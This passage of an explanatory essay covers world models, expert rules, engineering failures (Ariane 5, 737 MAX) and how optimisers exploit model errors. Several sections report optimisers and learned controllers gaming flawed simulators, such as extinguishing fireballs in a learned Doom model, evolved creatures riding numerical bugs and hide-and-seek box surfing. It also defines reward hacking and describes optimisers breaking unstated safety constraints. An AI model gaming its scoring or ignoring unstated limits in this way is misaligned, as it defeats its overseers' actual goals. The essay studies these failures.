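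A planner using the finished model had an average of 9,951 in the bank after 50 simulated days. It averaged 4,853 with a model that predicted each uncertain quantity separately, and 1,670 with a diagram that started from random links. So the false link did little harm here, but a badly wrong diagram led to worse results than having no diagram.

The search could link only quantities already on the list. If an engineer gave such a system the pump's speed, flow and pressure but forgot the filter, the search could never connect the filter to anything. Someone could check the resulting program line by line and find no false statement. The data might still show that something was missing, because the real flow would fall further below the forecast each week, but a person or a language model would have to suggest the filter as the reason.

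## Expert rules and heuristics as world models

An experienced pump operator may work from a rule of thumb, such as "when the flow drops below 50, add 200 rpm", without a simulator or a fitted model. This heuristic specifies a situation and an action but not the action's effect, though anyone who follows it still relies on a prediction of that effect.

### The prediction inside a rule

A rule of the form "in situation A, do B" is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false. But it depends on an implicit prediction, because following it makes sense only if doing B in situation A will turn out better than the alternatives.

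In that form the prediction is too vague to fail, because someone can nearly always find a sense in which things turned out better. A testable version has to specify how to recognise the situation, which outcome to measure and when, and what to compare it with. For the operator's rule, it might be that when the gauge reads below 50, adding 200 rpm will make the flow a minute later at least 8 litres higher than it would have been at the old speed. In symbols, with Y for the flow after a minute:

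E[Y | A, do(add 200 rpm)] − E[Y | A, do(nothing)] ≥ 8

The prediction is true with a clean filter, when the difference is 10 litres, but false with a clogged one, when the difference is 5 litres.

People can follow the same rule but predict different results. A second operator might expect a gain of only 3 litres, and that prediction would still hold with a clogged filter. To find out what an expert expects, someone has to ask the expert or watch for results that surprise them.

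Whether a rule is good advice depends on the alternatives as much as on the size of its effect. If extra speed gains 5 litres but spending ten minutes cleaning a clogged filter would restore 15, a rule to increase speed is bad advice even though the gain is real.

A rule also leaves out the reasons for it and the range over which it holds. Suppose the operator adopted this rule because the well's level falls in dry summers and a faster pump makes up for it. A new employee who inherits the rule will also apply it when the filter clogs, because the gauge looks the same. Someone who knew the reason would check the well's level first. The operator may also respect limits that the rule doesn't mention, which a later section discusses.

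### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Many experts can't state their rules. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when such people deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Klein had studied experts who get it right. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

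Kahneman and Klein both accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has stored in memory. Klein and his colleagues found that commanders of fire crews usually thought of only one option, rather than choosing between two as the researchers had expected. The commanders imagined carrying it out, went ahead if it seemed likely to work, and otherwise changed it or moved on to the next. So they used a heuristic to propose an action and a mental world model to check it.

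Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must have stable relationships between cues and later events, or between cues and the outcomes of possible actions. The person must also have had a good opportunity to learn these relationships through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, although they couldn't at first explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the cues. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a rule learned on an adult ward would have misled the nurses.

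Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. The experts in Philip Tetlock's long study of such forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

The conditions apply to tasks rather than to people. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors may be good with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. Experts' confidence doesn't show where their skill ends. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

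Feedback can also be quick, plentiful and misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. His forecasts came true, but his routine relied on the false implicit prediction that examining a tongue does no harm. Seeing more patients would only have made him more confident. He could have discovered the error by leaving some of the suspected cases unexamined.

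### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case.

Grove and colleagues published a much larger review in 2000, covering 136 studies, mainly in medicine and clinical psychology. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were better in 63 studies (46 per cent), there was no difference in 65 (48 per cent), and the clinicians were better in 8 (6 per cent). The formulas had a clear advantage, although clinicians did at least as well in more than half the studies.

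Much of the advantage comes from consistency. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on 11 scales of a personality test. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's diagnoses. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. All its medical knowledge came from that clinician's diagnoses, but it always produced the same diagnosis from the same scores, while people often judge identical cases differently.

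Kahneman and Klein don't think these results show that experts are incompetent. Most of the studies involved noisy situations with weak cues, and none found that clinicians had missed a strong cue that the formula used. Formulas also do better when almost everything is predictable and people fail through lapses of attention. But a formula needs the right variables, a body of similar cases, and conditions that don't change much.

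Some apparent differences in accuracy between rules and doctors may be differences in caution. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that the two probably differ because they use different thresholds for calling a result positive. Suppose a doctor and a formula both give a patient a 10 per cent chance of having a blood clot. If the doctor orders a scan at 5 per cent or above and the formula's threshold is 20 per cent, the doctor will miss fewer clots but order more needless scans. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm missed clots and needless scans do.

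These comparisons also concern who is ill or who will relapse, so they test observational predictions. A formula can predict deaths more accurately than any doctor and still be a misleading guide to treatment, as the pneumonia model was for patients with asthma.

### Why a simple rule can beat a better-informed one

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that rules of thumb can be more accurate than elaborate methods, as well as quicker. One of his examples is a fielder catching a high ball. The fielder watches the ball and runs so that the angle of gaze stays constant, without estimating the ball's speed, its spin or the wind. The implicit prediction is that a fielder who does this will end up where the ball comes down. This holds when the ball is already high, but a ball that is still rising needs a different rule.

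Part of the case is statistical. Suppose an engineer looks after many wells. An extra 100 rpm adds 5 litres on average, but the figure varies between wells with a standard deviation of 1 litre. A single test run measures a well's figure with a random error that has a standard deviation of 3 litres. Assuming 5 litres everywhere gives an average squared error of 1² = 1, while averaging n test runs at each well gives 3²/n = 9/n.

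| Test runs per well | Squared error, measuring each well | Squared error, assuming 5 litres |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 36 | 0.25 | 1 |

With fewer than nine runs, the engineer predicts better by ignoring the measurements, even though "5 litres" is slightly wrong for nearly every well. So a false rule can predict better than a method that would eventually give the right answer. A more sophisticated method would combine the rule with the measurements, giving the measurements more weight as they accumulate, but using it requires knowing how much wells vary and how noisy the tests are. The simple rule doesn't adjust if all the filters start to clog.

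The two camps therefore disagree less than their reputations suggest. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise exists but emerges only under conditions researchers can specify.

### Ariane 5 and the speed of Ariane 4

Engineers also inherit rules, sometimes in software. On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course on its first flight, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4.

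The software ran in two identical units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One step converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might overflow in conversions like this. They protected only four, because the computer had a workload limit and they reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

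The implicit prediction that the velocity number would stay small enough to avoid overflow was true for Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number overflowed about 30 seconds after lift-off.

The Board found no reference to the engineers' reasoning in the source code and described the assumption as "essentially obscured, though not deliberately". The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. A reviewer would therefore have had trouble finding either the reason for the decision or the range of speeds it covered.

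An overflow need not have destroyed the rocket, but the specification required a unit to shut down after any such error so that the backup could take over. This rule rests on a prediction that the backup will still be working, which is reasonable if faults occur at random. If each unit fails independently on one flight in 1,000, both will fail on one flight in a million. Here both units were running the same software on the same trajectory, so an overflow in one meant an overflow in the other. The backup had shut down a fraction of a second before the active unit did.

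Up to this point, the false beliefs had all been predictions. The failed unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. This gave the computer a false representation of the rocket's orientation, so it swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The calculation that overflowed had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the ground crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, and the Board presumes that the project kept it because changing software that worked well seemed unwise. That heuristic is usually sensible, but it rests on the prediction that unchanged software will keep behaving as it did, which holds only if the software gets the same kind of input.

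Tests could have exposed the problem. Engineers had simulated the whole flight using software models in place of the two units, partly because they considered the units already qualified. When investigators later ran the real software with the actual trajectory, it failed in the same way. The Board recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption in the code about its input values. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency announced that it would switch the function off after lift-off and stop the units from shutting down when they detected a fault.

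### The 737 MAX: a false angle and a false forecast

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing added a rule-based function called MCAS to counteract this. In manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down if the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) exceeded a threshold.

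The plane has two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator's review of the plane, lists this as the first safety issue. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. Automatic commands pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board. The pilots countered all but the last few commands, and the crash killed 189 people. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right, and 157 people died.

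MCAS's designers expected moving the stabiliser to lower the nose, and it did. But the system's representation of the plane was false, because the nose wasn't too high.

Boeing had classed mistaken activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it predicted that pilots would recognise the movement, counter it and follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The NTSB found that these assumptions were consistent with official guidance.

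Boeing tested how pilots would respond in a simulator, but the test simulated only the stabiliser's movement. In the air, the false reading also made the control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing therefore relied on the test result for a situation it had not tested. On the two accident flights and on the Lion Air plane's previous flight, the crews responded in different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions.

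The prediction about timing was also wrong. The US House Transportation Committee (2020) reported that federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten and called the condition "catastrophic". Engineering News' *Indonesia report on 737 MAX crash faults Boeing design* gives the assumed time as three seconds. The first automatic push on the Lion Air flight lasted about ten seconds, so a pilot who needed that long would have begun to respond only after it ended. CBS News reported that Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were incorrect.

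The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by the KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how the crew of the previous Lion Air flight handled the same fault with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. The captain cut off the electric control of the stabiliser, and they landed safely. But he hadn't understood how the problems were connected, so his written report omitted both the runaway stabiliser and the switches he had used, and the next crew never learned what had worked.

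Even that action worked only in some conditions. The Ethiopian crew appear to have used the same switches, but by then the plane was badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the controls. It appears from the flight data that they later turned the electric control back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. Compliance would show only that Boeing followed the approved method for assessing hazards. That method allowed Boeing to make an assumption about how pilots would behave, and the assumption was false.

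### Heuristics written by AI

AI systems now discover heuristics too. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to write programs and scores each program automatically. Google Cloud explains that AlphaEvolve then feeds the scores back to the models so that they can write better programs.

One result was a rule for Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine has idle processors but no free memory, no job can use those processors. The rule compares each job's needs with the free processors and memory on each machine, and favours machines where the job would leave less unusable capacity. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources and had been in use for over a year by May 2025.

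Google first scored the candidate rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tried the chosen rule on more recent workloads and measured its effect in the data centres. The simulator results were evidence only that the rule would have worked well on jobs like those in the records, and only if the simulator was accurate. Results from real machines are much better evidence, because the rule's implicit prediction is about what happens when someone follows it. The figure of 0.7 per cent still depends on an estimate of how the old rule would have handled the same jobs, and some sites could have done worse even if the average improved.

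The search kept this rule because it scored well, so no engineer's reasoning came with it. People can reconstruct a reason by reading the code, which gives them some idea of the conditions in which the rule works. A rule that weighs processors and memory should do well while those are the scarce resources. If network capacity became scarce instead, the rule might send jobs to machines without enough of it, and this could go untested through a year of good results.

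Other results from AlphaEvolve are easier to check. It sped up one component of Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which engineers can confirm by timing the old and new versions and comparing their outputs. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve also improved DeepConsensus, a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which cut variant detection errors by 30 per cent. The change to DeepConsensus improved a representation rather than a world model.

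## Why optimisers find the errors in their models

A rule like Google's for Borg can score well in a simulator because it is good, or because the simulator has an error that favours it. The more candidates an optimiser compares, the more likely that at least one benefits from a large error, and the optimiser may choose that one because of its high score.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an engineer uses a model to score 100 pumping schedules, each of which would deliver 50 litres per minute. Each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 litres per minute. The largest of 100 such errors is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations, or 5 litres per minute. If the engineer picks the schedule with the highest score, that score will be about 55 on average, but the schedule will deliver only 50, even though none of the scores was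 biased.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three equally good options, in which the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. The curse is weaker when one option is much better than the rest, because that option can usually rank first without being overestimated. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction changed some of the paper's figures but confirmed this pattern.

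If all the scores are equally uncertain, the option with the highest score is still the best bet, and only the forecast is wrong. If some are more uncertain than others, the choice can be wrong too, because an uncertain option can outrank better ones, as titotal explains in *The best cause will disappoint you*. Suppose one well-tested schedule delivers 52 litres, and its score has an error of 1 litre. Twenty untested schedules deliver 50 litres each, and their scores have errors of 5 litres. The highest untested score will be about 59 on average, so the engineer will almost certainly pick an untested schedule and get 2 litres less.

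Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what the engineer knew beforehand. If the true flows of schedules usually vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 2, the corrected estimate is

50 + (score − 50) × 2² / (2² + error²)

After correction for likely error, an untested schedule's score falls from 59 to 51.2 and a tested schedule's falls from 52 to 51.6, so the tested schedule ranks higher. The correction requires a rough estimate of how large the errors are, which is hard to get for actions nobody has tried.

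Errors can distort a policy search more than this example suggests. The 100 errors were independent, but a single error in a world model can raise the scores of a family of policies, and an optimiser can adjust a policy step by step to exploit that error further.

### How one-step errors add up

A model scores a plan by making many predictions in a row. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how wrong the total can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ, so no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ), a number also known as the *effective horizon*. The model's rewards are off by at most ε_R. Its next-state probabilities are off by at most ε_T in total, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. For any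 policy, the true value V and the model's value V̂ then satisfy

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The first term, for errors about rewards, grows with the effective horizon because each error affects only one reward. The second, for errors about the next state, grows roughly with the square of the horizon because each error can affect every reward that follows.

Suppose the pump earns 1 point for each minute it runs. The model predicts that the pump will run for ever, but the pump has a 1 per cent chance each minute of breaking down for good. The model's probabilities for "running" and "broken" are each off by 0.01, so ε_T is 0.02. Its rewards are correct, so ε_R is 0.

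| Effective horizon (minutes), also the highest possible value | Largest error the lemma allows | Actual error for this pump |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

In the last row, the lemma allows an error ten times the highest possible value, so it gives no information. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof lets the model misplace another 1 per cent of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. They prove a tighter limit:

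|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

The pump's actual error equals this limit in every row, so no general limit could be lower. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that any improvement has to come from how people train models rather than from better analysis.

An optimiser picks the policy that looks best in the model. That policy can fall short of the truly best one by up to twice the limit, because the model may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one.

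These formulas use the model's largest error in any state. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that averages the error over the states and actions the policy visits inside the model. This average can differ greatly from the error on the training records. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version based on the error in the records, which needs an extra term for how far the policy departs from the policy that produced those records. When an optimiser changes the policy, it can change which states and actions the policy visits, and therefore which errors matter.

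### Fireballs that went out

Besides the driving game described earlier, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller to play a version of the video game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game.

The researchers recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and trained the memory part, M, to predict the next frame's code and whether the player would die. They then trained the controller inside M instead of the real game.

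In early experiments, the controller found movements that kept M's monsters from shooting at all in some rounds. When a fireball began to form, the controller extinguished it by moving in a certain way. These moves don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller received M's internal memory as an input, which made it easier to find movements that pushed that memory into favourable states.

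They made exploitation harder by adding noise. A setting called the *temperature* controls how randomly the program draws the next code from M's probabilities.

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

The controllers that scored almost perfectly inside the model did no better than random play in the real game. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so a controller trained at that temperature didn't have to discover a trick, and nothing in its training rewarded dodging.

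At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game. Fireballs moved less predictably, and the player sometimes died for no reason. A controller that survived this did even better in the real game. At 1.30, the extra difficulty began to interfere with learning. Scores varied widely from round to round, so the best temperature is uncertain, and a researcher can find it only by trying the controllers in the real game.

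### Creatures that ran on simulator bugs

Optimisers also exploit errors in simulators that people have written. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve designs on a computer by keeping the best-scoring designs and randomly changing them.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on how well they swam. His simulator first used Euler's method, whose numerical errors added energy. The errors were small for ordinary movements but built up for fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the energy they gained from the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

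Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. Their simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out with a strong force. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers increased the damping, set a minimum size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

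Repairs like these can take several rounds. Physicists gave William Punch a model of the forces between carbon atoms, and his program searched for structures that had low energy under that model. The program placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, the next search found a structure that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to that collection, includes a well-known case from simulated hide-and-seek. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let players push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps through the walls and out of the play area. The simulator was the game, so these moves did win. They would reveal a false prediction only if someone used the simulator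 to forecast what people could do with real boxes and ramps.

### Two policies in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, proposes a formal definition of model exploitation. Let J(π) be a policy's true value and Ĵ(π) its value according to the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π', for which

J(π) > J(π') but Ĵ(π') > Ĵ(π)

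Suppose that running the pump slowly delivers an average of 54 litres over a month, while running it fast delivers 50 because the filter clogs. A model that predicts 55 for slow and 60 for fast is exploitable because it ranks fast above slow. A model that predicts 74 for slow and 70 for fast is off by 20 on both, but it isn't exploitable with respect to these two policies because it ranks them correctly.

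The paper's main theorem covers any set of policies that contains a policy and all slight variations of it. If the policies in the set rank differently under the model than in reality, and neither ranking has them all tied, the model is exploitable.

The proof treats a policy as a list of adjustable probabilities, one for each action in each state. At any policy, one direction of adjustment raises the true value fastest, and a possibly different direction raises the model's value fastest. If these directions differ anywhere in the set of policies, some small adjustment raises one value and lowers the other, so the model ranks the policies before and after it in the wrong order. If the directions agree everywhere, the two values always rise and fall together, so they rank the policies the same way.

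The result still holds if the optimiser searches only near-optimal policies, or only almost deterministic ones. Restricting the search to sensible policies therefore doesn't rule out reversals.

Any two different rankings disagree about some pair of policies, and the theorem adds only that at least one of these disagreements doesn't involve a tie. Its practical importance depends on how often a model with errors ranks a large set of policies exactly right, which must be rare.

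### How this differs from reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A controller rewarded for high gauge readings might learn to jam the gauge. It correctly predicts a high reading, and the fault lies in the objective. When a controller exploits errors in its model, the objective may be exactly what the engineer wants, but the controller doesn't get the score it predicted. Rewriting the objective won't fix a model that wrongly predicts what the pump will do.

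In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking by the same kind of reversal, but with two reward functions in one environment rather than two transition functions with one reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that for every case of model exploitation, there is a second reward function that produces the same reversal in the true environment. However, some cases of reward hacking can't be reproduced by changing the transition function. Suppose one reward function gives a controller a point for each press of a green button, and another gives a point for each press of a red one. The two conflict, but if the controller is rewarded for green presses, no error in its model of the pump could make it predict more reward from pressing red.

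The two problems also differ when an optimiser chooses from a short, fixed list of policies. Apart from some special cases, there is always a different, informative reward function that causes no reversals on the list. The new paper shows that there is no such guarantee for transition functions. In its counterexample, every possible model ranks the three listed policies in the same order, so an error in the model cannot change the optimiser's choice. The missing guarantee is therefore no reason to avoid short lists. An engineer who uses a model to choose between two pump speeds needs only a model that ranks those two correctly.

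### How far ahead a model is safe

Since small reversals may not matter, the paper also defines a model as *ε-exploitable* if it reverses two policies that differ by more than ε both in reality and in the model. Let δ be the largest share of next-state probability that the model misplaces for any state and action, which is half of ε_T. With rewards between 0 and 1, the model can't be ε-exploitable if the effective horizon is no longer than

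H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The paper calls H the *safe horizon* and derives it from Lobel and Parr's limit. If the model misplaces 1 per cent of the probability and the engineer will tolerate a reversal of 1 point, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2, or 11 steps. To extend it to 101 steps, the engineer would need a model that misplaces only 0.01 per cent. A rougher rule is that planning is safe up to √(ε/δ) steps.

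The square root makes long-range planning look very demanding, partly because the tolerance stays at 1 point while the possible total grows. If the engineer instead accepts a reversal of 10 per cent of the highest possible value, the same formula gives about 12 steps for the first model and about 1,100 for the second.

The safe horizon describes the worst case. In one of the paper's examples, the highest possible value was 10 and the model misplaced up to 81 per cent of the probability. The theorem allowed reversals of up to 8.79 points, but the largest that occurred was 0.66. In another example, the model misplaced up to 64 per cent of the probability, and the largest reversal was 4.35 points.

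The guarantee is hard to use with a learned surrogate because it depends on the model's largest error across all states and actions, including those missing from the records. If the model is completely wrong about even one action, the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε.

### Can an exploitable model still give good policies?

A model is exploitable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, but an optimiser uses only the policy the model ranks highest. A model could misorder many bad policies and still rank an excellent one first. If it reverses two policies whose true scores are both within 1 point of the best, that mistake lowers the true score of the chosen policy by at most 1 point. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a meaningful safety concern.

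There is good evidence for this objection. Ha and Schmidhuber's model couldn't track the number of monsters in the room, but the controller trained in it at a temperature of 1.15 easily solved the real game. The crude simulator for the robot Spot also produced policies that worked in reality. Value equivalence, discussed earlier, is an attempt to build models that are accurate only where accuracy affects the choice of action.

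The theorem therefore allows planning with an imperfect model to succeed, but it implies that low average error doesn't guarantee that the policy that scores highest in the model is good. That score can't show whether the policy is good either, since the Doom controllers that scored highest in the model scored lowest in the game.

### Short rollouts, ensembles and penalties

Designers often reduce the effect of model errors by keeping simulated sequences, called *rollouts*, short. The program starts from a recorded state, runs the model for a few steps, and adds a learned estimate of the remaining rewards. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, some studies use fewer than about 10 steps because the error grows with the square of the effective horizon.

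The drawback is that the program relies more on the learned estimate, which can itself be far too high. With γ at 0.99, the estimate keeps 95 per cent of its weight after 5 steps but only 13 per cent after 200.

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained on the same records from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to be close together where data is plentiful and further apart where it is scarce, so the spread gives a rough measure of uncertainty. A program can subtract a multiple of this spread from the predicted reward, which lowers its estimates most for unfamiliar actions. Suppose three models predict flows of 60, 61 and 62 litres at a familiar speed, and 55, 70 and 85 at a speed nobody has tried. The new speed has the higher average, 70 against 61, but subtracting one standard deviation leaves about 58 against 60, so the program stays with the familiar speed. A stricter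 method, MOReL, treats any highly uncertain step as leading to a dead end.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows how pessimism can make a program miss a better option. In its example, the program chooses between two gambling machines but has records only from the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the program always plays the first machine, even if the second pays out every time. Without a penalty, it tries the second machine briefly and then stays with the better one. This loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better. A brief trial does little harm in this example, but testing an unfamiliar speed on a town's only pump might do much more.

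Ni and colleagues then built Neubay, a system with 100 models and no penalty. It ends a rollout only when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the records. Many of its rollouts lasted hundreds of steps. The table gives average scores on 12 simulated walking and running tasks when the researchers changed one setting at a time.

| Version of Neubay | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 80.1 |
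| 20 models | 71.6 |
| 5 models | 65.9 |
| Small penalty (0.2) | 80.4 |
| Large penalty (5) | 57.4 |
| Rollouts end once disagreement exceeds 99% of the recorded cases | 45.1 |
| Rollouts end once disagreement exceeds 90% of the recorded cases | 22.5 |

Shorter rollouts did badly because the estimates of later rewards became far too high. Short rollouts can still work in systems that also use penalties, the best of which averaged 83.6 on the same tasks. In a set of maze tasks, the best such system scored 64.9 and Neubay 28.8. Neubay did relatively well when the records came from poor policies, as the gambling example would suggest. On one task with better records, adding a penalty raised Neubay's score from 54.2 to 105.8.

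For each dataset, Ni and colleagues chose two of Neubay's settings by checking its results in the true environment. This is common practice on these benchmarks, but an engineer who has only records can't do it.

Collecting new data is a more direct remedy. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest running the controller in the real environment, adding the resulting observations to the training data, retraining the model and repeating. The new data then cover the states that the optimiser steers towards, including those where the model was wrong. The drawback is that the controller has to make each mistake in the real environment at least once.

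Ensembles also can't reveal errors that all their models share, because those errors produce no disagreement. If none of the 100 models has a variable for the pump's filter, they may all make the same false prediction.

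## How hidden state makes optimisers break unstated constraints

People often keep a machine safe through habits they never write down. Their records then contain no accidents, so a model fitted to the records does not show that the habits matter. An optimiser using that model may abandon a habit for a small gain and cause the harm that the habit prevented.

### The pump's bearings

Suppose an engineer wants to find the most profitable speed for the pump, whose dial runs from 0 to 100. The operators' records list the speed s and the profit for each hour, and a simple formula fits them almost perfectly:

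profit = 2s − 0.01s²

The first term is income from the water. The second is the cost of electricity, which rises faster than the speed. The formula gives the highest profit, 100, at a speed of 100. The operators never went above a speed of 80, where the formula gives a profit of 96. The optimiser therefore turns the dial to 100 to earn about 4 per cent more. But the bearings overheat above 85, and running at 100 destroys them.

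The operators stayed below that limit because an older colleague had told them to. Nobody recorded the condition of the bearings, since it never caused any trouble. If h is that condition, a model without h can learn only an average over the conditions that occurred while the operators were in charge:

P̂(profit | s) = Σ P(profit | s, h) P_old(h)

The bearings were always sound, so the formula is a forecast for a pump with sound bearings. A correct forecast for the optimiser's plan would replace P_old(h) with the probability of each condition at the new speed. At a speed of 100 the bearings will almost certainly fail, but the model still predicts a profit of 100. Its forecasts stop being true when the optimiser runs the pump differently from the way the operators did.

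The operators' choices affected the condition of the bearings, not the other way round, so the condition was not a confounder. The optimiser's move to 100 is also an example of model exploitation.

The gain is small compared with the damage. If new bearings cost 2,000, the pump would have to run 500 hours at the higher speed to pay for them. An optimiser given the limit would choose 85 and earn 97.75. A person might not think a 4 per cent gain was worth running at a speed nobody had tried, but an optimiser that compares only scores will raise the speed by a quarter to get it.

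Banning untried speeds would save the bearings, but it would not prevent every failure of this kind. Suppose the operators ran the pump at 80 for eight hours a day and at 40 overnight. The well's level fell by a metre an hour during the day and recovered at night. The formula gives a profit of 96 at 80 and 64 at 40, so an optimiser would run the pump at 80 all night too. If the intake is 12 metres below the water's surface, the pump runs dry after 12 hours, even though the records contain thousands of hours at 80.

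### Variables left out of the objective

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warns that a system optimising a function of n variables will often set some of them to extreme values if its objective doesn't depend on them. The result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. Because the objective gives no weight to them, the system will accept any change in them for the slightest gain in its score.

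Some writers doubt that optimisers break unstated constraints so often. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts that this is likely when a system maximises something and pushes it to unusual values, but suggests that it might be less likely when the variables only have to reach plausible values. For example, a controller that has to deliver about 50 litres a minute has no reason to run the pump at full speed. But demanding steadiness can also be dangerous, as the title indicates. A controller that had to hold the flow within a hundredth of a litre might change the speed constantly and wear out the motor.

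*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that extreme values are likely only if the system has perfect knowledge of its environment, which it never has. The pump is a counterexample, because its optimiser has very little information and treats its formula as complete. Uncertainty would make the optimiser more cautious only if the optimiser allowed for the possibility that the formula was incomplete.

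In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of Russell's claim. In their model, the world has L attributes, and people prefer more of each, but the attributes compete for shared, limited resources. The objective counts only J < L of the attributes, and the optimiser keeps improving its score until it can go no further.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the state would not be final.

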